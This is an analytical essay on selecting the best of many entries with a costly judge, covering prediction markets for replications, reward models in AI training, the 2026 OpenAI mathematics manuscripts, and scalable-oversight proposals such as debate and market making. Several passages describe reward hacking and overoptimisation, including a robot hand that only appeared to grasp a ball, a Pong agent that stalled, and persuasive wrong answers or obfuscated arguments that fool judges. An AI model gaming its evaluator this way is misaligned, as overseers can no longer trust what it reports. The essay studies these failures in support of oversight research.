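Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results of SCORE, the latest large project, which DARPA funded. The project took claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 of them, about 4%. Roughly half of the replications succeeded, so always making the same guess would have been right about half the time. A team that ran prediction markets was right 78% of the time, and a team that used structured group discussions was right 76%. Each figure uses the measure most favourable to that team.

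In all of these studies, prices had no effect on which replications took place. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, came closer to Hanson's design by using prices to choose most of the replications. Social scientists traded on 41 online experiments, knowing that the researchers would replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. In the high-priced group, 83% of the studies replicated, compared with 33% in the low-priced group. This is good evidence that prices can separate strong candidates from weak ones even when they determine what gets tested. It doesn't show whether the study with the highest price was more likely to replicate than the one with the fifth-highest.

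### Can software predict the judge?

The foundation would need fewer traders if a program could predict the specialist. The research nonprofit Ought and researchers at Oxford explored this in a project called *Predicting Slow Judgments*. A slow judgement is one that takes research or careful thought. A single example might take five hours, so it is hard to collect enough to train a model. The researchers hoped to make up for the shortage with many quick guesses.

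In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two kinds of question. Some asked which of two quantities was larger, such as whether a blue whale weighs more than 50,000 kilograms, and others asked whether a politician's statement was true. For each question, people gave a probability within seconds and then had two chances to revise it, with up to about four minutes in total for the quantities and eight for the political statements.

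Models then predicted the final answers. The table gives their mean squared errors, where lower is better. The last column is for models trained with only a small fraction of the slow answers, as would be necessary if slow answers were expensive.

| | Always guess 50% | Best model, all training data | Best model, few slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Political statements | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

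The neural networks barely improved on guessing 50% every time. One of the two best models used only other people's answers to the same question, not the question's wording or the identity of the person answering, so it could not have predicted anything about a question that nobody had answered yet. If the foundation used such a model, it would still need a crowd to read every entry.

Evans and colleagues blame the data for much of this. The quick and slow answers were too similar, because a few minutes of extra thought often changed little. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind. The language models of 2018 were also far weaker than today's, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

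Newer systems have also struggled to predict replications. SCORE included three automated forecasting methods, including a prediction market populated by bots. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems' forecasts agreed modestly well with human forecasts but did not predict which claims would replicate. In learning what people expect of a paper, the systems may have picked up the same superficial cues that mislead people.

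A later contest suggests that software is getting better at predicting whether studies will replicate. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median entry was right 51% of the time in the first round and 63% in the second. The third round used a different set of studies, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* warns that the models may have predicted too many successful replications because more studies had replicated in the earlier rounds. An organiser who trained a model on one specialist's verdicts could have the same problem when the topic of the contest changed.

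### Markets compared with simpler methods

Several of these experiments also collected forecasts without a market, usually by asking people for their opinions before trading began:

| | Measure | Market | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafo and colleagues | Correlation | 0.71 | 0.80 (survey) |
| Dreber and colleagues | Correct predictions | 71% | 58% (survey) |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | Correlation | 0.43 | 0.26 (survey) |
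| SCORE | Correct predictions | 78% | 76% (group discussion) |

The market did better than the survey in three of the four cases, but the difference in SCORE is tiny and the confidence intervals in the 28-replication study overlap heavily. In the REF experiment, the market's predicted scores were closer to the real ones than the survey's, despite the lower correlation. This was partly because the opening price of 2.75 happened to be a good guess for the weaker departments.

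Choosing good forecasters seems to matter more than choosing between a market and a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared markets with polls, and elite forecasters with ordinary ones, in a forecasting tournament. The elite groups did much better in both formats, although the ordinary groups were three times as large. The gap between elite and ordinary groups was bigger than the gap between markets and polls. Hanson's summary, *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, reports that the tournament had 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, and that people who traded with his market maker did better than those on an ordinary exchange.

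An organiser can't easily identify the best forecasters from a one-off contest, because a single noisy verdict gives almost no evidence of who is good at predicting the judge. *WOMAC* (2025) proposes a way of ranking forecasters that handles noisy outcomes better than the standard one, but any such method needs forecasts on many questions. An organiser who regularly runs contests with the same specialist would therefore have a real advantage in identifying them.

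Some evidence also suggests that markets predict poorly when there is a lot to trade. *Prediction Mechanisms* (Healy, 2008) compared a market with three other methods in complicated laboratory settings. The market did poorly, and polls that paid people for accuracy and let them revise their answers over several rounds did better. A contest with 256 entries and a few dozen traders is similarly complicated.

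The foundation could run such a poll itself. Readers would state the chance that one entry would beat another, and the foundation would pay them according to their accuracy on the pair that the specialist compared. A rich submitter couldn't gain influence by placing a large bet, though someone could gain it by using many accounts. The foundation would have to pay every reader, whereas a market maker's largest possible loss doesn't depend on how many people trade. A simple average would also mostly ignore someone who is very confident about one obscure entry, but a market would give her more weight.

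### How much checking does a bad crowd need?

The crowds in these experiments had little reason to mislead anyone. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a trusted judge can make use of a crowd even if most of its members are careless or hostile.

In their model, n people rate n items. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, but nobody knows which ones, and the others may rate however they like and may conspire. A fraction β of the items is good. The judge wants a list that contains almost all the good items, with at most a fraction ε of bad ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the judge has to rate about

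1/(βε²)

items, and each member of the crowd has to rate about

1/(βα³ε⁴).

Neither number grows with n, so the judge does no more work for a million items than for a thousand. If the share of reliable raters halves, each rater has to do eight times as much work, but the judge's work stays the same.

The crowd's ratings alone would not be enough. If a third of the raters are reliable, the rest could form two groups of the same size, each consistently praising its own favourites, and all three groups' ratings would look equally coherent. Comparing their ratings with the judge's shows which group to believe. She chooses which items to rate at random, so a dishonest group can't limit its honest ratings to the items she will check.

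The theorem assumes that the organiser decides at random who rates what, and that reliable raters broadly agree with the judge about which items are better. The REF and replication markets test the second assumption. If the judge sees a merit that every rater misses, no rater is reliable in this sense and checking can't help.

The guarantee is also of little practical use to the foundation. If half the raters are reliable, 10% of the items are good and the judge will accept 10% bad ones, the formulas require 1,000 ratings from the judge and 800,000 from each rater, ignoring constant factors. A contest with 256 entries is far too small for that. Somebody would also still have to pick the best entry from the resulting list of good ones.

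### Systems that use the idea

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar method for moderating online discussions, but did not trial it. A trusted moderator would rate a sample of comments, and software would learn to predict those ratings from readers' votes. The predictions would determine which comments other people saw. A reader's votes would count only as far as they helped to predict the moderator's ratings, so voting more often would not by itself bring more influence.

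Deep Funding, a project from the Ethereum cryptocurrency community, applies a similar scheme to grants. Ethereum relies on so many open-source software projects that no committee could work out how much credit each deserves. Anyone can submit a model that divides up the credit. A human jury compares a small sample of projects, and the models that best fit the jury's answers determine who gets the money. As in Hanson's contest, people compete to predict a judge who examines only a few items. But Deep Funding needs a reasonable estimate for every project, while Hanson's buyer needs only one good item.

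In the MineRL BASALT competition, which began in 2021, entrants trained AI agents to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft that have no automatic score, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Entrants first compared one another's agents, and paid evaluators came in later, at about $100 per entry. With 256 entries, paid evaluation from the start would cost $25,600. Human players still performed much better than the winning agents, and no selection method can pick an agent better than the best one entered.

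In 2025, Geodesic, an AI safety research group, announced that it would use markets to help choose projects for a student research programme. Traders would bet on how well each project would turn out if the group ran it. As in other decision markets, nobody would find out how the rejected projects would have turned out. In Hanson's mechanism, by contrast, the judge can compare any two finished entries.

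Conferences have tried another easily collected source of information, authors' opinions of their own papers. In 2023, the machine-learning conference ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank them. Software can then change the reviewers' scores by the smallest amount that makes them fit the author's order. If reviewers give two papers 6 and 8 but their author thinks the first is better, both papers get 7. In *Analysis of the ICML 2023 Ranking Data*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. They found that the adjusted scores estimated a paper's expected review score better than the original scores did.

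Some of the same researchers have since proposed using authors' rankings of their own papers to help choose best-paper awards. Authors want to win, but this method limits what they can gain by lying, since an author can raise one of her papers only by lowering another. In theory, she does best by ranking honestly if each extra point on a paper's score is worth at least as much to her as the one before. The ICML experiment didn't test this, because the conference did not use the rankings in its decisions. An organiser of Hanson's contest could also ask anyone who submits several entries to rank them, and show the rankings to traders.

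### Large prizes and close rivals

The chemists in these markets had £30 each and the psychologists had $100, but none of them had a $10,000 prize at stake. Dreber and colleagues stopped people from trading on replications they were helping to run, whereas Hanson would let submitters bet on their own entries. The chemists may well have wanted their departments to look good, but moving a price could not change a department's grade. Munafo and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how to counteract attempts to game a market like theirs. The laboratory studies of manipulation included traders who wanted to move prices, but not submitters competing for a large prize.

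A good overall correlation also doesn't mean the crowd can find the best entry. Suppose predicted and actual quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. The best of 256 entries is on average 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, but the entry with the highest prediction is on average only 2.83r standard deviations above it. With the mock panels' correlation of 0.48, that is 1.36 standard deviations, or roughly the top 9% of entries. With the REF market's 0.71, it is about 2.0, or the top 2%. Either result would satisfy a buyer who wants a good entry, which is all Hanson promised, but not one who needs the very best.

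Choosing among the leading entries is harder still. In the REF market, Cambridge was an easy pick because its predicted score was well above everyone else's. Among the seven entries that the prices ranked second to eighth, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only about 0.1. Imperial ranked second by price but tied for sixth on actual score. Seven entries are too few to settle much, and their actual scores were close together, between 3.23 and 3.43. But in a contest with many good entries, differences this small would usually decide the winner. An organiser could test whether traders can detect them by paying the specialist to compare each of the five highest-priced candidates with the other four, which would cost $5,000 for a single round.

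## The same structure in AI training, and what selection does to a judge's errors

AI developers already choose among large numbers of outputs using software that predicts a human judge's decisions. The commenter who told Hanson that AI training needs no check for copying had helped write *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The commenter also thought that markets and AI training methods generally correspond closely.

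Christiano and colleagues wanted software to learn Atari games and control simulated robots from human preferences alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. This can take thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to rate all of it would cost far too much. So they trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward.

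### The reward model as a market price

While the agent practises, people watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and say which they prefer. The reward model keeps adjusting to fit their verdicts, and the agent keeps adjusting to the reward model. Most parts of Hanson's contest have a counterpart here:

| Hanson's contest | Training on human preferences |
|---|---|
| Submissions | Samples of the agent's behaviour |
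| Market prices | The reward model's scores |
| A judge who compares one pair | People who compare hundreds or thousands of pairs |
| The prize | An adjustment that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely |
| Bonds and derivative challenges | Nothing |

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r1 and r2, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^(r1) / [e^(r1) + e^(r2)].

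A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and two points gives 88%. Hanson's standard market maker uses the same formula to price two contracts, with x/b in place of r.

Both systems also reward accurate predictions of the judge's verdict in the same way, whether or not the verdict is right. A reward model that gave probability P to the verdict a person then reached has a loss of −ln P, and training reduces the total loss. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ makes b ln(p′/p) if the event happens, which is b times the reduction in the same loss, from −ln p to −ln p′.

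People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that the reward model cut the amount of interaction with people by a factor of roughly 1,000, a large reduction for the time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results with 5,500 comparisons on Atari games were mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip.

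Those comparisons took three to five seconds each. At the specialist's rate of $500 per comparison, 700 would cost $350,000. A developer can spread that cost over everything the model later produces, but a foundation running one contest can't. Hanson needs only one comparison because his traders are expected to know something about the judge already, whereas the 2017 reward models had to learn people's preferences from scratch.

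The cost of judging is still a problem for long work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, in 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of grading long proofs for reinforcement learning, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

### Why a single owner needs no copying rule

Hanson's mechanism needs a rule against copying because its submitters compete for one prize. In training, one developer owns every output and doesn't pay for them separately, so it loses nothing if the fiftieth output reuses the best idea in the third. Training is meant to make good ideas recur. The developer also has no use for bonds or challenges, because a model doesn't hold back its best work to keep it from being stolen.

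Near-copies can still waste money. If 100 outputs have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, because the model keeps producing much the same idea, the best is only 1.25 standard deviations above average, which is worse than the best of ten independent outputs. If all 100 were independent, the best would be 2.51 standard deviations above average.

People outside the company can also lose credit for their ideas. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results that had cost roughly $2,000 in computing. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. An open contest between several companies' models and human writers would need a copying rule for the same reason Hanson's does.

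### Writing a good answer and failing to pick it

Developers also use reward models to choose among finished outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Guan and Du's knockout among eight answers is a pairwise version of this. Either method can discard a correct answer.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one 70% of the time. If a fraction f of the answers entering a round are right, the fraction leaving it is on average

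f² + 2f(1 − f) × 0.7.

This is the formula for winning Hanson's two random draws, with f in place of the price. With eight independent answers, at least one is correct 83% of the time, but the knockout picks a correct one only 43% of the time. So in 40% of cases, the model writes a correct answer but the knockout picks a wrong one. With 64 answers, at least one is almost certain to be correct, and the knockout picks a correct one 72% of the time.

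More answers always help in this example, because the judge's errors don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer. Real judges may have weaknesses that lead them to favour some kinds of wrong answer.

### The most satisfying explanation

One of Hanson's readers objected that a contest settled by a judge will find the most satisfying explanation, which may not be the most accurate or informative, and worried that people could exploit the judge's biases. The reply was that the explanations people give one another already have this problem, so the mechanism would be no worse.

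That defence of the judge is reasonable, but it leaves out the effect of choosing from a large field. Suppose the specialist scores 100 entries, and each score is the entry's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest is on average 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, above the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general formula for how much of such a lead comes from true quality. The share is half when quality and error vary equally, so the winner's true quality is on average about 1.77 above the mean, and the other 1.77 is error. A perfect judge would have picked an entry with a true quality averaging 2.51 above the mean.

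The winner is still much better than a typical entry, so the reply holds up in this case. But the foundation will think the winner is about twice as far above average as it is. These errors also make a large field less useful, since the foundation would need about 3,000 entries to get a winner as good as the one a perfect judge would find among 100.

A market can remove some of the error. Traders can't know whether the specialist will be tired on the day, so their prices average over her moods. But they can predict her lasting tastes, such as a weakness for confident prose, and will profit from doing so. Suppose passing moods and lasting tastes each account for half of the variance in her errors, and traders know her tastes perfectly. The entry they expect her to like best then has an average true quality of 2.05, up from 1.77, but the part of its lead that comes from her lasting tastes also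 rises, from 0.89 to 1.02.

These figures assume that the writers don't know about her tastes. With $10,000 at stake, those who do know will write to please her.

The reader suggested keeping the judge's identity secret. That would make her quirks harder to exploit, but also her good judgement harder to predict. The foundation could instead name a panel of specialists and draw one at random after the market closes. Traders could still study the panel's standards, but they could reliably profit from a bias only if most of the panel shared it.

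### When predicting the judge better makes the choice worse

We can add a convincing wrong answer to the earlier example. The model gives a right answer 20% of the time, an obviously weak answer 79% of the time, and a convincing wrong answer 1% of the time. The judge still prefers right answers to weak ones 70% of the time, but she also prefers the convincing wrong answer to either of the others 70% of the time.

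The table compares a knockout with an idealised market whose traders know all these preferences. As before, they back any entry that beats every rival more often than not, so the market picks a convincing wrong answer whenever there is one.

| Answers | Knockout picks a right answer | Knockout picks a convincing wrong answer | Market picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
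| 8 | 42% | 3% | 77% |
| 16 | 51% | 4% | 83% |
| 64 | 67% | 7% | 53% |
| 256 | 74% | 13% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 71% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 65,536 | 22% | 78% | under 0.1% |

With 8 or 16 answers, the market does much better than the knockout, but with 256 it does far worse. Among 256 answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one is wrong and convincing, and the traders back it even if they know it is wrong. Real traders would miss some of these answers, which would protect the buyer a little.

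The percentages are made up, and the result depends on the judge preferring the wrong answer. If she preferred right answers to convincing wrong ones even 51% of the time, knowledgeable traders would back a right answer. Before opening a contest to hundreds of entries, the foundation could test for this by planting persuasive explanations it knows to be false and seeing how often the judge prefers them to true ones.

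### Over-optimising a reward model

Experiments with reward models show the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues needed far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict its verdicts, then used them to select among a language model's answers or to train the language model. With more selection or training, the large model's scores for the answers rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

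For best-of-n sampling, they measured the strength of selection as

d = √[ln n − (n − 1)/n],

and found that the true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000.

Best-of-n sampling is a fairly gentle form of selection because d grows slowly, from 1.9 for 100 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If the true score peaked at 100 answers and the formula continued to hold, losing the whole gain would take about 5 million answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started, because each adjustment builds on the last. In these experiments, the true score also peaked higher with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

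Independent bell-curve errors only slow improvement, so they can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues mostly blame outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the model may go on rewarding length when the extra words are useless. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in the video game Pong. When they stopped collecting new comparisons early, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

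Larger reward models held up better. More data helped too, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At $500 each, 2,000 comparisons would cost the foundation $1 million.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that adjust the language model directly to fit human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the truth and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also worked well for these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias is not enough.

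Developers would like to know how many human comparisons they need for a given amount of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Researchers are still looking for accurate laws.

Hanson's market has an advantage over a fixed reward model because traders can read an unfamiliar entry and consider how the specialist would react to it. Developers get a similar benefit by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that updating the reward model k times during reinforcement learning adds an amount proportional to ln k to the final score.

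But this only improves predictions of the judge's verdicts, and the judge can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out such errors, because the large reward model's scores counted as correct by definition. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A market that perfectly predicted the human evaluators' verdicts would have favored the same behavior.

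### 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians a very large version of the foundation's problem by publishing 722 manuscripts written mostly by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

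Checking them is much slower. If a specialist needed one working week for each family, she would take more than seven years.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

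Even experts found some of the papers hard to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the manuscripts, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Such a verdict takes almost no effort to get, but she can't tell from it whether the paper or ChatGPT is wrong.

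OpenAI had also tried expert review on a smaller scale. In February, it attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without experts. After the experts gave feedback, OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably right, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that experts had found an error in a proof OpenAI had previously been confident about.

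The number of failed attempts affects how far the accepted proofs can be trusted. OpenAI chose the 722 manuscripts because it considered them significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 3,600. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and only 5% of the wrong ones will accept 400 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

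### What formal proofs change

Some of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results don't have one.

A formal check of this kind suits a large field much better than a human judge does. It takes little compute to run, so traders don't need to predict the result, and eloquent writing has no effect on it. In the example with 4,000 problems, it would reject practically all of the 180 wrong proofs that the reviewer let through. Most of the effort goes into translating each argument into Lean, and the model can do some of that itself.

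People still have to check that the translation matches the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would have been relying on an argument that nobody had checked.

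A formal check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important. The ten results from August all had Lean proofs, but the proofs didn't reveal the missing citations. *Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post about the October release, argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems only because solutions are a proxy for new understanding. On that view, hundreds of correct but unreadable proofs would score well on the proxy but add little new understanding.

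A buyer looking for the most important result could combine the two kinds of judgement. The organiser would admit only entries with a formal proof and an expert-checked statement, and traders would bet on which one a specialist would consider more important. A persuasive but wrong proof could no longer win, although a writer could still exaggerate a result's importance. The foundation can't do the same with explanations of a forecast, because no one can state the reason for a price rise as a theorem and have a computer check it.

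## Helping the judge with arguments: debate, market making and contributors that collude

Hanson's contest needs a judge who can tell which of two entries is better. The commenter who likened it to AI training pointed out that AI developers will eventually want answers to questions that no trusted judge can answer. Supervising work that people can't easily judge unaided is called scalable oversight.

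Traders could bet on future events instead of on the judge's verdict. If the foundation wanted a plan for reducing a town's unemployment, it could pay traders based on the unemployment rate two years after adopting the plan. But the commenter warned that predicting outcomes raises problems much like the usual ones in AI safety. For example, the plan with the best forecast might lower the official rate by changing who counts as unemployed.

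Predicting the judge more accurately doesn't help if she prefers a persuasive wrong explanation to a right one. Her verdicts have to improve. Debate and market making are two proposals for improving them by giving her arguments.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The simplest version works like this:

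1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers first and says Alaska, then Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice has to name the best one, because otherwise Bob can name a better one and win. Two strong debaters can therefore replace many entries, and the judge still makes only one comparison.

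She may get that comparison wrong, though. Bali sounds warmer, so she prefers it until Alice points out that her passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater can say nothing more that would change her mind. It can stay short because the debaters follow a single line of argument and leave out everything that wouldn't affect the result.

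In Hanson's final comparison, the specialist reads A and C, but nobody has the job of telling her what is wrong with them. Both submitters want the $10,000, so the foundation could turn the comparison into a debate by letting them criticise each other's entries before she decides. Debate has no market for choosing which two entries to compare, so a buyer with 256 entries could use market prices to pick two and a debate to compare them.

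A developer could do the same with two outputs sampled from a model, by giving each debater one to defend and asking the judge which is better. If the outputs are too long to read, such as 100-page reports, Irving and colleagues would have the debaters show the judge only short passages. They would also train a reward model to predict her decisions, so that she judges only some of the debates. In their basic design, the debaters choose what to defend, so neither has to lie. If the outputs are assigned instead, one debater may have to defend a bad one.

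Even modest help from a debate could make a market much more likely to pick a right answer. In the earlier example, well-informed traders choosing among 256 answers backed a right one only 8% of the time. If criticism from a rival led the judge to prefer right answers to convincing wrong ones in 60% of comparisons instead of 30%, the traders would back a right answer almost every time.

### What a judge could settle in theory

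Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues explored the consequences of this claim by replacing the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question. H can solve problems in the class P unaided, and if an AI system proposes solutions for it to check, H can also solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

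A reply from a second AI system extends the range further. Alice wins a debate about question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

meaning that she has an argument x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect play solves everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time.

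For example, suppose Alice claims that 1,024 donations total $80,000, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to give a total for each half of the list. If the two totals add up to $80,000 and her claim is false, at least one of them must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single donation, which the judge can look up. The judge has then done ten additions and read one record. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting all the prime numbers up to a very large limit.

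They call this an analogy because it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes on the small questions. People are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If the specialist starts with a false belief, a debater may not be able to talk her out of it.

In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, even though losing to any of the nine possible lies counted as a defeat. This fell to 74.4% when the other program didn't have to commit to one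 digit. Both programs could only show the judge real pixels, whereas people arguing about why a forecast rose can make false claims that are much harder to check.

### Arguments too long to check

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, may miss the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into 100 technical claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but still have to guess where the error is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

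The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) let the honest side win with limited computing power, but they require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. If Alice can't find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

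Bob is much like a market maker, since he posts prices and Alice has to find one worth betting against. If her 100 claims contain a flaw that neither of them can find, he can lower each one's price slightly, and she can't show that any particular price is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a false argument, using not much more computing power than Alice. An honest Alice can win if she finds a stable way to break up her claim, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. An argument that needs all of its 100 independent steps to be right is unstable. It has a 90% chance of holding if each step is 99.9% likely, but only a 13% chance if each is 98% likely. An argument that needs any 80 of the 100 is almost certain to hold in either case.

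Some true arguments can only be made in the unstable way, and Alice loses if she makes them. This is a deliberate choice in favour of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish these arguments from unstable false ones. The definition of stability has changed. Three of the six authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training one model to predict what a person will end up believing. A second model, the adversary, looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

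1. The market maker forecasts the chance that the person will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary writes an argument to move that forecast as far as possible in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
4. The two models repeat this until the forecast stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives her own probability.

Training rewards the market maker for forecasts close to the person's final probability and rewards the adversary for moving those forecasts. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the market maker.

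Hubinger explains the idea with an ordinary market. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the person answers yes. A trader with an argument that would raise her belief to 90% can buy the contract, make the argument and expect a 50% return. If his argument would instead lower her belief to 30%, he can buy "no" at 40 cents and expect a 75% return. The price is stable only when no remaining argument would change her mind. A good market maker would therefore predict, before anyone has made an argument, what she would believe after hearing all of them.

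For this to work, each model must optimize only its reward for the current step. An adversary that plans ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger thinks this short-sightedness is easier to check for than the kind debate requires, where a model may plan within a debate but not across debates.

The three methods ask different things of the judge:

| | Pick-a-best | Debate | Market making |
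|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides | Which entry is better | Which debater did better | What the answer is |
| Subject of the forecasts | Which entry will win | None needed | What the judge will finally believe |
| Who gains by arguing | Nobody, officially | Both debaters | The adversary |

Hanson's traders can profit from predicting the specialist's mistakes but have no formal way to correct them, whereas Hubinger's adversary profits from correcting a mistake if it can find an argument that persuades her.

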